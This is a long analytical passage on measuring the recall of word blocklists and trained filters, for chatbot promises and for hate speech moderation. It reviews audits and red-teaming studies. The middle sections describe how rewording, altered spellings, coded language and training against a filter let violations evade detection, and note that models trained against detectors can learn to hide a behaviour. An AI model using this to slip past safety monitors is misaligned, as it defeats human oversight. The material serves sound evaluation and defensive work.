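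The DailyDialog labels and the detector can disagree without either being wrong. DailyDialog's class includes accepting or declining an offer and agreeing to do something within the conversation, while the detector covers only actions that come later. The DailyDialog label would be too broad for the shop, because "No, thank you" declines an offer and commits nobody to a payment. A developer who buys a ready-made commitment detector should therefore check which definition its training labels followed before asking how accurate it is.

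Researchers met this difficulty long before chatbots. In *Requests and Commitments in Email are More Complex Than You Think* (2008), Lampert, Dale and Paris wanted to build a tool that would find requests and commitments in workplace e-mail. They found so many borderline cases that even people had trouble labelling the training data. In *An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues* (1998), people could not reliably recognise when two speakers had reached an agreement. The researchers therefore used labels for single utterances, such as offers and commitments, which people had applied more consistently. They warned that analyses of agreement based on one person's labels are questionable.

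Later e-mail tools avoided some hard cases by keeping only the clear ones. For *Smart To-Do* (2020), which turned commitments in e-mails into to-do items, researchers ran a trained classifier on 500,000 sentences and kept the roughly 29,000 it classified with at least 90% confidence. That suits a reminder tool, because a user loses little if it misses a vague commitment. A filter has to catch vague promises too, because a customer may rely on one. The people who wrote the to-do items also saw the previous e-mail in the thread, if there was one, because a sentence like "I'll send it tomorrow" doesn't identify what the sender will send.

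The two people in the empty-commitments study agreed so well because they had a written guide listing what to include and exclude, and because they judged single replies to requests that almost invited a promise. The shop could write a similar guide. Before anyone counts how many promises the blocklist misses, the shop would have to decide, for example, whether "I'd expect this to be sorted out by Friday" is a promise.

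### Checking promises in regulated services

In regulated industries, an assistant should avoid outright promises and may also have to tell customers that it isn't promising anything. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The benchmark separately checks whether the assistant achieved the right result, such as filing the correct dispute, and whether it followed the required process.

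The process check applies fixed rules to what a program can read from the log, such as the order of steps and whether the customer confirmed the details. A judge model compares the conversation with a checklist for each task, which can include a ban on unsupported promises about the outcome. No part of the check depends on a list of forbidden words, and required disclosures don't need exact wording.

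Of 840 runs, 582 achieved the right result, but only 116 of those followed the process. The judge model alone rejected 329 of the other 466, the fixed rules alone 38, and both 99. Without a check on meaning, most of these violations would therefore have gone unnoticed. Yu and colleagues don't give a separate figure for promises, and many failures were missing disclosures or skipped steps, so the results don't show how often the models promised too much.

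The judge agreed with an expert on 106 of 120 runs (88.33%). It caught 83 of the 93 runs the expert failed and wrongly rejected 4 of the 27 the expert passed. The researchers had used these runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

A rule about promises can require a notice that no promise is being made. In one insurance run, the assistant recorded a "no-promise" notice for a draft request to review a claim, then corrected the draft. The benchmark's software submitted the corrected draft after the simulated customer confirmed it. The judge marked the run down partly because the notice was not properly carried over to the corrected draft. A notice such as "We can't promise that your claim will succeed" would trigger the shop's blocklist, just as the assistant's polite refusals do.

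## How much abuse do word lists catch in content moderation?

Researchers have studied word-based filters longest in content moderation on social platforms. Much of this research concerns hate speech, which is abuse that targets people for their religion, ethnicity or other group membership. Some hate speech is *implicit hate*, which contains no slurs or profanity. For example, a profanity list would not match a comment that members of some group "belong in a zoo".

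### An audit of Twitch's chat filter

On Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming platform, a tool called AutoMod holds back viewers' chat messages that it classes as hateful, sexual or otherwise unwanted. Each streamer chooses how strict it is. At launch, Twitch described AutoMod as a combination of machine learning and natural language processing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s Twitch chat gets nicer with AI-powered moderation* (2016). A test of AutoMod can therefore show how heavily a trained filter relies on particular words, but not how a pure blocklist would perform.

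Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, ran such a test with more than 107,000 pre-labeled comments. They opened channels that only they could see, so no stranger would read the abuse, and set AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs to the maximum. One program posted the comments, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third logged those that AutoMod held back.

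The comments came from four datasets. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains social media posts, and the Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets. For DynaHate, trained annotators wrote comments to fool a classifier. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains statements written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In the table, the false alarm rate is again the share of harmless comments that the filter blocked.

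| Dataset | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 19% | 9% | 42% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% | 54% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% | 86% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% | 70% |
| All four | 22% | 16% | 56% |

AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful comments overall and more than 90% in the two datasets of implicit hate. On DynaHate, it blocked hateful and harmless comments at the same rate, so a block was no evidence that a comment was hateful.

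The overall figure depends on the mix of datasets and isn't an estimate for Twitch's real chat, where slurs may be more or less common. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive. Posts that most but not all annotators found offensive therefore counted as harmless, which makes AutoMod's precision look worse than it was. But the 19% recall is for the clearest cases, and it fell when the researchers included less clear ones.

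The ToxiGen labels were assigned using the type of prompt given to GPT-3 and a classifier's score, not by people. When Hartvigsen and colleagues had people read a small sample of statements generated from hateful prompts, the readers judged about two thirds of them toxic. Even if a third of the statements labeled hateful in the audit were harmless, and AutoMod correctly allowed all of them, its recall on the rest would be only about 10%.

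### How much depends on the slur

Shukla and colleagues used a language model to look for swear words in the hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, and it found none in 89.8% of them. This figure partly reflects the choice of datasets, because nearly all of ToxiGen is free of profanity.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers picked 110 offensive posts that Twitch had missed and that contained no slurs, then used a program to replace the ordinary name of each group with a slur for the same group. Twitch blocked all 110 edited posts. Since nothing else in the posts had changed, the slurs must have caused the blocks.

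Raising AutoMod from its lowest active level to its highest increased recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus only from 5.3% to 6.4%. AutoMod also did not take the surrounding conversation into account. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful posts whether the researchers sent them alone or mixed them with 100 harmless ones.

Some messages disappeared before they reached AutoMod. Most contained particular slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch first applies a blocklist to the whole platform. With AutoMod's filter for race and religion switched off, this earlier stage accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people, but only 6.1% on hate against Jews and 8.6% on hate against Muslims. They attribute the difference to one notorious slur that appeared often in the messages that disappeared.

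AutoMod also blocked many harmless uses of sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow such words when a speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences, such as educational ones, using 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at the maximum. Ordinary chat contains far fewer such phrases, so these figures apply only to people who discuss the subjects the filter covers. A streamer could exempt a phrase, but that would also let abusive uses of it through.

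For comparison, Shukla and colleagues gave seven language models (2 to 70 billion parameters) the text of Twitch's guidelines and asked them to judge whether each of 10,000 comments, half of them hateful, broke the rules. Without any training examples, the models generally had higher recall than AutoMod and a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the datasets are public and the models may have been trained on them. A live chat also leaves little time to check each message. Still, the text alone was evidently enough to detect much of what AutoMod missed.

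### Testing one kind of sentence at a time

An overall recall figure doesn't show which kinds of sentence a filter gets wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *HateCheck* by borrowing the software engineering method of testing each function of a program separately. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 sets of short test sentences.

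Eighteen sets contain different kinds of hateful sentence, such as threats, slurs or hate phrased as a question. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. Five people labelled each sentence. The researchers dropped any sentence that fewer than four of them labelled as intended, along with others built from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

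The researchers tested four systems in late 2020 and early 2021, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the share of sentences that two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, classified correctly. RealToxicityPrompts also used Perspective to score GPT-2's outputs.

| Kind of sentence | Correct result | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | Flag | 66.0% | 50.0% |
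| A group described as disgusting or vile | Flag | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| Implicit hate | Flag | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Slurs that a group uses for itself | Pass | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Pass | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Pass | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All hateful sentences | Flag | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless sentences | Pass | 48.2% | 86.6% |

Little is public about how SiftNinja worked, but its results look much like those of a slur list. It caught half of the sentences with slurs and almost none of the rest. Among the harmless sentences in which people use a slur for their own group, it flagged all 66 that contained one of four slurs and passed all 15 that contained a fifth. It passed nearly every sentence without a slur, hateful or not, so its high score on negated hate isn't evidence that it could handle negation.

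Perspective caught far more hate but wrongly flagged sentences that negate or report a hateful statement. Two classifiers the researchers trained had the same weakness and let through only 12% to 13% of the negated sentences. The shop's blocklist makes this mistake when it blocks "I can't promise a refund". A trained filter can raise the same kind of false alarms as a word list even when its recall is much higher.

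The researchers chose how many sentences of each kind to include in HateCheck, so its percentages don't estimate performance on real posts. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good score shows only the absence of one particular weakness. But the method is easy to adapt. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten languages, with 27 tests in nine of them and 25 in Mandarin. The shop could write similar sets for promises with a listed word, promises without one, refusals to promise, and quotations from its refund policy.

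### How few matches are hate speech

Word lists do even worse when they include every term that someone has used hatefully. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) tested terms from Hatebase, a public collection of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found Twitter users who had used a listed term, collected those users' tweets, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three people labelled each tweet.

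Only 5% of the tweets were hate speech according to most of their labellers, and 1.3% according to all of them. The list would therefore have had a precision of about 5% as a hate speech filter. Another 76% were offensive but not hateful, and many of these quoted rap lyrics or used strong language among friends. The remaining tweets included many harmless uses of words such as "bird" and "charlie", which Hatebase lists because some people use them as slurs.

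The 5% figure depends on the definition of hate speech. Davidson and colleagues used a strict one, and they cite a comparable Twitter study in which 11.6% of tweets counted as hate speech. Some labellers also seem to have skimmed the tweets, since they marked one that objected to the name of the Washington Redskins as hateful. But even if the figure were twice as high, about nine in ten matches would be false alarms.

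Every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, so the study can't measure how much hate the list missed. When the researchers trained a classifier on the labelled tweets, it caught 61% of the hateful ones, and the hateful tweets it misclassified as harmless tended to contain no slurs or curse words. The researchers recommend a small list with high precision over a large one with high recall. That makes sense for a platform that doesn't want to silence its users, but the shop may prefer to make a few needless apologies if that means its filter misses fewer promises.

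Lists also become less accurate as words acquire new meanings. "Snowflake" is now also a political insult, but a list that includes it will block weather reports. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) looked for words with a harmless sense that have gained or lost a hateful one over time. They combined nine existing lists into 21,263 entries and filtered them, partly with language models, down to 19 words, which together have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones. The filters were strict, so 19 is not an estimate of how many such words exist. Such words are hard to list because both senses remain in use.

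### How people change their words after a ban

People who want to discuss a banned subject can also change how they write about it. In 2012, Instagram banned hashtags that promoted eating disorders, such as "thinspo", and users replaced them with altered spellings. In a 2016 study of posts from 2011 to 2014, Chancellor and colleagues identified 672 variants of 17 tags that Instagram had banned or placed under a warning, or about 40 per tag.

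Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, analysed 2.4 million posts that contained at least one of 17 original tags or their variants. In 51% of the posts, only variants appeared, so an exact match on the originals would have missed them. Some common variants, such as "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", were ordinary word forms rather than attempts at evasion.

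Approximate matching would have helped, since variants one edit away from the original tag, such as "anarexia", appeared in 41.1% of the posts. Variants two edits away appeared in 2.1%, three away in 9.6%, and four away in 10.4%. But the more distant spellings became more common over time. In Stewart and colleagues' statistical model, the odds that a post contained any variant rose by about a third each year, after allowing for how long its author had been in the community.

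Newcomers drove the change, using more variants when they were new than they did later. Posts with more heavily altered spellings also received more likes, so the variants may have signalled group membership as well as helped users evade the ban. Use of variants didn't grow rapidly on Twitter over the same period, which suggests Instagram's ban was responsible, although the two sites differed in other ways.

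Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), a summary of the Chancellor study, reports that posts tagged with variants mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. The headline adds that banning words "makes it worse", but the difference could also exist because the most troubled users were the most eager to keep posting. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to sources of help.

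Users can disguise a word by replacing it as well as by changing its spelling. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes *algospeak*, vocabulary that users adopt to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". Some users choose a harmless term because blocking it would also block its ordinary use. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) gives the example "#edsheeran", presumably chosen because the singer's name begins with the initials of "eating disorder".

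A *dog whistle* is an expression with one meaning for the general public and another, often hateful, for a particular group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) compiled a glossary of more than 300 dog whistles and found that harmful content containing them escaped toxicity detection.

Current language models recognise much, but far from all, of this coded vocabulary. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, had two people mark the coded expressions in 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 found 48% of the marked expressions, DeepSeek V4 found 53%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 62%. The shares rose to 62%, 59% and 66% respectively when the prompt also described 11 ways of encoding a meaning, such as altered spelling, emoji and metaphor.

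Simpler methods did much worse. One used numerical representations of meaning to compare the words in each post with known coded terms, and it classified 51.5% of the posts correctly. A program that always answered "no" would have been right 55.2% of the time, because 44.8% of the posts contained a coded expression. The researchers deliberately collected extra posts with likely coded terms, so the 44.8% doesn't show how common such language is. Not all coded language is abusive, because people also use it to talk about suicide or sex without losing their audience.

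### Hate speech written by a model

ToxiGen shows that a language model can write hate speech that almost entirely avoids profanity. Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted examples for training better classifiers, but implicit hate is hard to collect because keyword searches miss it. They gave GPT-3 sets of neutral or implicitly hateful sentences written by humans, each set about one of 13 minority groups, and let it continue in the same style. They read many of the results and added the best ones to the example sets. This produced 274,186 statements, about half from hateful prompts.

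The researchers searched the statements for words on a public profanity list, after removing ambiguous ones such as "bloody", and 98.2% contained none. Among the statements from hateful prompts, the list matched about 3% on average, ranging from 0.2% for statements about people with mental disabilities to 6.1% for those about Asian people. If all of these statements were hateful, the list would have a recall of about 3%. The figure is low partly by design, since the examples in the prompts were chosen for their lack of slurs. The result therefore shows that GPT-3 could write such statements without the listed words, but not how often it usually did.

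Three people rated each of 792 statements from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive or abusive). The researchers classed 30.2% of the statements as harmful and 4% as ambiguous. Of the harmful statements, 94.5% counted as hate speech, even though they contained no slurs. Most raters thought a human had written the statement in 90.5% of cases. They judged the statements about equally harmful whether they imagined that a person or an AI system had written them.

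However, all three raters agreed on whether a statement was harmful, ambiguous or harmless in only 55% of cases, although at least two agreed in 93%. Some of the supposed errors of any hate filter are therefore sentences that careful readers disagree about.

### From people's posts to models' outputs

A filter that looks for slurs will miss implicit hate whether a person or a model writes it. AutoMod's recall was 7% on GPT-3's statements and 6% on people's tweets, so a developer can't assume that a model's more regular prose will make its hate easier to match. Trained detectors do seem to perform somewhat better on model-written hate than on people's posts. *HateBench* (2025) found this difference, but also found that detectors struggled with text from newer models, which have larger vocabularies. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated the comparison, and most detectors again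 had an F1 score at least 0.1 lower on human posts. Neither result directly concerns word lists.

False alarms may be more common on models' outputs than on people's posts, because an assistant has to quote an offensive phrase to explain why it is offensive, and often negates a hateful claim to correct it. Perspective wrongly flagged most sentences in HateCheck that quote or negate hate in these ways.

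Precision figures don't transfer, because precision depends on how common violations are. If a share *p* of outputs are violations, a filter with recall *r* and false alarm rate *f* has a precision of

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Half of the Implicit Hate Corpus comments in the audit were hateful, and AutoMod's precision on them was 70%. If only one in 1,000 of a chatbot's replies were hateful, a filter with the same 6% recall and 3% false alarm rate would have a precision of about 0.2%, or one correct block in 500.

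The constant change in coded language carries over only partly to generative models. Instagram's users invented new spellings because the old ones stopped working, but a deployed model normally gets no feedback on which of its replies a filter has blocked. It can still pick up coded terms from its training text, as Grok apparently did with "every damn time", and a new version may use different words. Developers could also recreate the pressure to adapt by rewarding a model in training for replies that pass the filter, because the model would then earn the same reward for rewording a violation as for leaving it out.

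## How much does recall fall when someone tries to get past the list?

If 60% of the promises in the shop's ordinary replies contain a listed word, the list's recall is 60% only while the assistant keeps wording its promises that way. Insistent customers, testers who look for failures, and training that penalises listed words all make promises without those words more likely. Recall measured on ordinary traffic therefore tends to overstate recall under these pressures.

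### Three kinds of pressure

A customer can get past the list just by asking repeatedly, without knowing that a filter exists. The filter blocks promises that contain listed words, so any promise the customer sees is one the list missed. Suppose 30% of the replies to a complaint promise a refund, and the list catches 60% of those promises. Each reply then has a 12% chance of giving the customer a promise. If customers ask five times, 47% of them (1 − 0.88^5) receive at least one promise, compared with 83% (1 − 0.7^5) without the list. The list still catches 60% of the promises, but of the customers who would have received a promise without it, only 43% now receive none.

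This calculation assumes that asking again doesn't change how the assistant answers. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), AI agents that had followed a rule usually (in 80% to 100% of cases) stuck to it when neutrally asked to double-check, but some models abandoned it more often. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) includes a conversation in which a user refuses to send photos and insists on a refund, and the model says it will proceed with the request. The shop's list would block that reply because it contains "refund", but the customer could ask again.

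A tester searches for outputs that get past the list and keeps only those that do. The filter has missed everything in the resulting collection, so its recall there is zero by construction. The collection is useful for proving that gaps exist and for testing other filters, but it can't be used to estimate how common the gaps are.

Training against the list changes the model itself. Suppose the assistant makes 100 promises, 60 of them with a listed word. After training, 5 of those 60 still contain a listed word, 30 have new wording, and 25 are gone. The list now catches 5 of 75 promises, so recall has fallen from 60% to 7%. The number of promises that reach customers rises from 40 to 70, although the drop from 60 blocks to 5 in the filter's log looks like success. Models trained against other kinds of detector have sometimes learned to hide a behaviour instead of dropping it.

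### A word list against people who search

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, collected data that shows how a word list's recall changes when people deliberately look for messages that a filter will miss. They asked crowdworkers for messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. The workers wrote 3,000 of these freely and another 3,000 over three rounds, in which they earned a point for each offensive message that trained classifiers marked as safe. The researchers retrained a classifier on the new messages after each round.

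Since all of these messages were meant to be offensive, the share containing a word from a public profanity list is that list's recall. The last column gives the recall of a classifier trained on the freely written messages and Wikipedia comments.

| How people wrote the messages | Recall of the word list | Recall of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 18.2% | 85% |
| Against classifiers, round 1 | 2.6% | 58% |
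| Against classifiers, round 2 | 1.5% | 20% |
| Against classifiers, round 3 | 1.2% | 8% |

The workers weren't trying to beat the word list, yet its recall fell by six sevenths in the first round. They didn't attack the classifier in the last column either, but it shared training data with the ones they did attack, which explains part of its fall in recall. The test set for each adversarial round had only 100 offensive messages. People wrote all the messages, so the figures don't show how far recall would fall on a model's outputs when someone provokes the model.

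### The same test before and after rewording

Another approach is to run the same test on a filter before and after rewording the text. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested eight regular expressions that block suspicious requests to a chat service this way. To find out which protection stops which attack, Maiorano built four dummy services. One had no protection, one had only those expressions, one had only usage limits, such as a cap on requests per second, and one had both, plus other protections.

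On a fixed set of 17 attacks, the list alone eliminated all 15 failures in the two categories it was designed for. On a broader set, it blocked only 6 of the 28 requests in those categories (21%). A language model then paraphrased each request five times, and the list blocked 5 of the 140 paraphrases (4%). Across all five categories, the list blocked 10% of the 60 requests and 2% of the 300 paraphrases.

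Part of this fall comes from the test's design, because the paraphrasing model was instructed to avoid the original's trigger words. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept the intent. The reported *p*-value of 0.004 was also calculated as if five paraphrases of one request were independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Recall did not fall for the usage limits, but they had blocked nothing on this test before the paraphrasing.

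An early version of the measurement counted every reply containing "I'm sorry" as a block, including a dummy service's polite stock answer. Phrase lists for detecting refusals produce the same error.

Trained filters can also depend on wording. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions, from blunt to indirect. Two judge models and two people checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne set each filter to flag 1% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 15% of the indirect ones. Of the four text filters, gpt-oss-safeguard was the least sensitive to wording, dropping from 76% to 59%.

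Indirect wording also made the model behind the filter more compliant. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts. The filters therefore missed requests most often when the model was most likely to comply. Further training on all three wordings, with harmless requests included, raised one filter's recall from 24% to 89% on the requests the model answers.

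Rewording doesn't always reduce recall this much. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested filters on typing errors, four styles of machine paraphrase and a human paraphrase. Recall fell for only one filter, by 1.3 percentage points. Translation changed the filters' decisions more. The results probably differ from Karne's because these paraphrases changed the style of a request but not how explicit its aim was. The paraphrases also weren't selected for their ability to get past a filter.

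Checking that a paraphrase keeps its meaning is difficult. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a judge model that accepted only pairs it was very confident about was right 92% of the time but recognised only 6.5% of the true paraphrases. A check this strict suits training data, but in a test of a filter it could discard the most heavily reworded paraphrases and make the filter look better than it is.

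### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers use *metamorphic testing* when they can't easily say what the correct output is for every input. They change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the result, and count any change in the result as an error. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied this to moderation software. They altered texts that the software had flagged, without changing the meaning, and counted how many then passed.

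The alterations imitated real ones. Annotators read 2,000 messages, found 1,476 toxic, and judged that the writers had deliberately disguised 121 of those (8%). From these, Wang and colleagues derived 11 kinds of change, mostly to spelling and single words. The table gives results for abusive language. The last three columns show the share of previously flagged texts that passed after a change, and the medians are taken across the kinds of change.

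| Software | Texts flagged before any change | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | 1,306 of 1,633 | 19% | 58% | 84% |
| Baidu | 985 of 1,515 | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| Huawei | 598 of 1,515 | 0% | 55% | 77% |
| HateXplain, an academic model | 659 of 1,633 | 5% | 86% | 91% |

The study's headline figures are its highest rates, which apply to an attacker who already knows which kind of change works best. All the rates leave out texts that the software missed before any change was made. Perspective flagged 80% of the unaltered texts. If it still missed the other 20% after a typical change, its recall would fall to about 34%.

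Two annotators rated 1,100 altered sentences to check that they were still toxic. The average rating was 4.51 on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement, and the two annotators' ratings were highly consistent (κ = 0.81). The results are more about disguised spelling than paraphrase, so they matter less for a model that spells correctly. Normalisation probably helped the commercial products, since Baidu and Huawei missed almost nothing when the change only added spaces or unusual symbols.

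Retraining greatly reduced misses on the same kinds of change. When Wang and colleagues added 300 missed texts to another classifier's training data, its rates of new misses fell from 12–81% to 0–6%, while its accuracy on ordinary texts fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. They did not test the retrained classifier on kinds of change absent from its training data. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) extended the method to image moderation with 21 kinds of change, and retraining helped there too.

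### Rounds of attack and retraining

DynaHate, one of the datasets in the AutoMod audit, came from repeated attempts to fool a classifier. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes how 20 trained annotators produced its 41,255 entries in four rounds. They wrote hateful and harmless texts, tried to make the classifier mislabel them, and saw its prediction immediately. The researchers improved the classifier by retraining it before each new round.

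| Round | All entries misclassified | Hateful entries missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% |

The classifier's recall on hateful entries rose from 51% to 70% after the first retraining and then stopped improving. The annotators were also becoming more skilled, so later retraining could still have helped. On a fixed test set from round 4, the first classifier had an F1 score of 61 out of 100, averaged over hateful and harmless entries, and the last had 76. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%, but some of the annotators' guidance covered the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests, so it wasn't a fully independent test.

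The rounds differed in other ways. From round 2, half the entries were small edits that usually reversed the correct label, and the annotators made these without seeing the classifier's verdict. Other annotators checked the labels and sent doubtful cases to experts. These checkers' agreement on the original entries, on a scale like κ's, fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4, so some of the later "errors" may be disputed cases, as in ToxiGen.

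The offensive-message study gives a fairer comparison of training data because it has as many adversarial messages as freely written ones. On round 3 messages, the classifier trained on adversarial messages had a recall of 50%, compared with 8% for the one trained on freely written messages. But it also raised more false alarms, and its precision on Wikipedia comments was 71%, compared with 82% for the other classifier.

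Similar training worked on a chatbot's replies. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) tested new replies in 180 conversations in which people had provoked chatbots, and three people judged each reply. A chatbot with no filter gave an acceptable reply 55% of the time. Adding a classifier raised this to 87.2%, and training the classifier on other provoked conversations raised it to 94.4%.

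DynaHate's classifier was still among the best detectors of hate written by language models in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*. Even so, *HateBench* recommends updating detectors continually as new models appear. A blocklist gains less from each update than a classifier can, because a new entry catches only wordings that match it.

### Success rates depend on effort

Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, often produces a success rate. That rate is a share of attempts or goals, so it doesn't measure the share of violations the filter misses. The share of goals achieved also rises with the number of attempts at each goal, just as GPT-2 was more likely to produce a toxic continuation in 25 tries than in one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success.

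In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect on Llama 2 7B Chat with 160 requests from an earlier study, which had reported a success rate of 31% with one reply per request. Without rewording the requests, they drew 50 replies to each at a more random setting and counted a request as successful if any reply succeeded. The success rate was then 83%.

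Errors in judging the replies distort these rates too. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. Some requests in the earlier study were harmless, so a helpful answer to them wasn't a failure. A shop that compares two blocklists therefore needs the same requests, number of attempts and definition of success for both, and a judge that is equally reliable on both sets of replies.

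Testers also improve with practice. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each additional message in a conversation and by about 4% with each task the tester had already done. Testers who were good at provoking the chatbot were also more likely to return for more tasks. A short test by newcomers will therefore find fewer unsafe replies than a long one by experienced testers.

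If testers fail to get past the list, that is only weak evidence that it can't be done. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts will all fail 37% of the time. Testers may also share a blind spot, in which case more attempts of the same kind add less evidence than independent ones would. A random sample of ordinary replies can put an upper limit on the share the list misses in ordinary traffic, but a search can't, because the tester chooses what to try.

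Evasion can also become easier again when the task changes. By the third round of the offensive-message study, only 18.3% of the workers' messages got past the classifiers. Dinan and colleagues then let the workers reply to a conversation instead of writing isolated messages. The improved classifier from the third round still judged each message without its context, and 76.8% of the messages got past it.

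## How can the missed share be estimated?

Reading only blocked replies can't show how many violations a list misses, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Suppose the shop's staff label every blocked reply and none of the replies that passed, and that a second shop has exactly the same blocked replies, but every reply that passed there was a violation. Both shops have the same labels, so any calculation gives them the same answer. To be right for the second shop, that answer has to allow for the possibility that every reply that passed was a violation. The proof applies to word lists, classifiers and any other filter, and adding more unlabelled replies doesn't help. Estimating the missed share therefore requires someone to read replies that passed.

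### What lawyers thought they had found

The best-known case of this mistake comes from legal document search. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied the defence team in a large corporate lawsuit. The team used IBM's STAIRS system to search nearly 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) for particular words or combinations of words. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into searches. The lawyers needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found that many.

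To estimate what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. Across the 40 scored requests, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The recall figures are upper limits, because the researchers didn't sample the rest of the collection, which could have held more relevant documents.

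The lawyers had no reason to be suspicious, because they saw only the documents the searches found, and about four in five of those were relevant. When the lawyers repeated five of the paralegals' searches themselves, their average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The searches failed because people had worded things in unexpected ways. For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" with some relevant names. People critical of what had happened called it an accident, but those who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began "We all know why we're here". For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. Blair and Maron spent over 40 hours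 following the different names for one technical system and stopped only because they ran out of time.

Larger tests gave similar results. The Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations run by a US government institute, simulated lawsuits using 6.9 million documents from tobacco companies. Lawyers played both sides and negotiated which keywords to search for. The table gives averages over 26 requests, taken from *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* by Oard, Hedin and colleagues.

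| Keyword query | Documents found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's proposal | 3,180 | 41% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's reply | 219,606 | 23% | 43% |
| First agreed version | 93,190 | 24% | 33% |
| Final version | 40,402 | 28% | 24% |

The final queries had an average recall of 24%, close to the previous year's 22%, but recall on individual requests ranged from 0.1% to 88%. Recall fell from the first agreed version partly because the organisers limited each query to 100,000 documents. Defendants, who would have to hand over the documents, proposed narrow queries with the highest precision and by far the lowest recall.

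True recall may have been lower still, because the calculation treated documents that no search had found as irrelevant. Assessors judged a few of these, and the results suggest that about 1.3% were relevant, though mistakes by the assessors could account for some of that. Each request had more than 5 million such documents, so even a small percentage would mean many missed documents.

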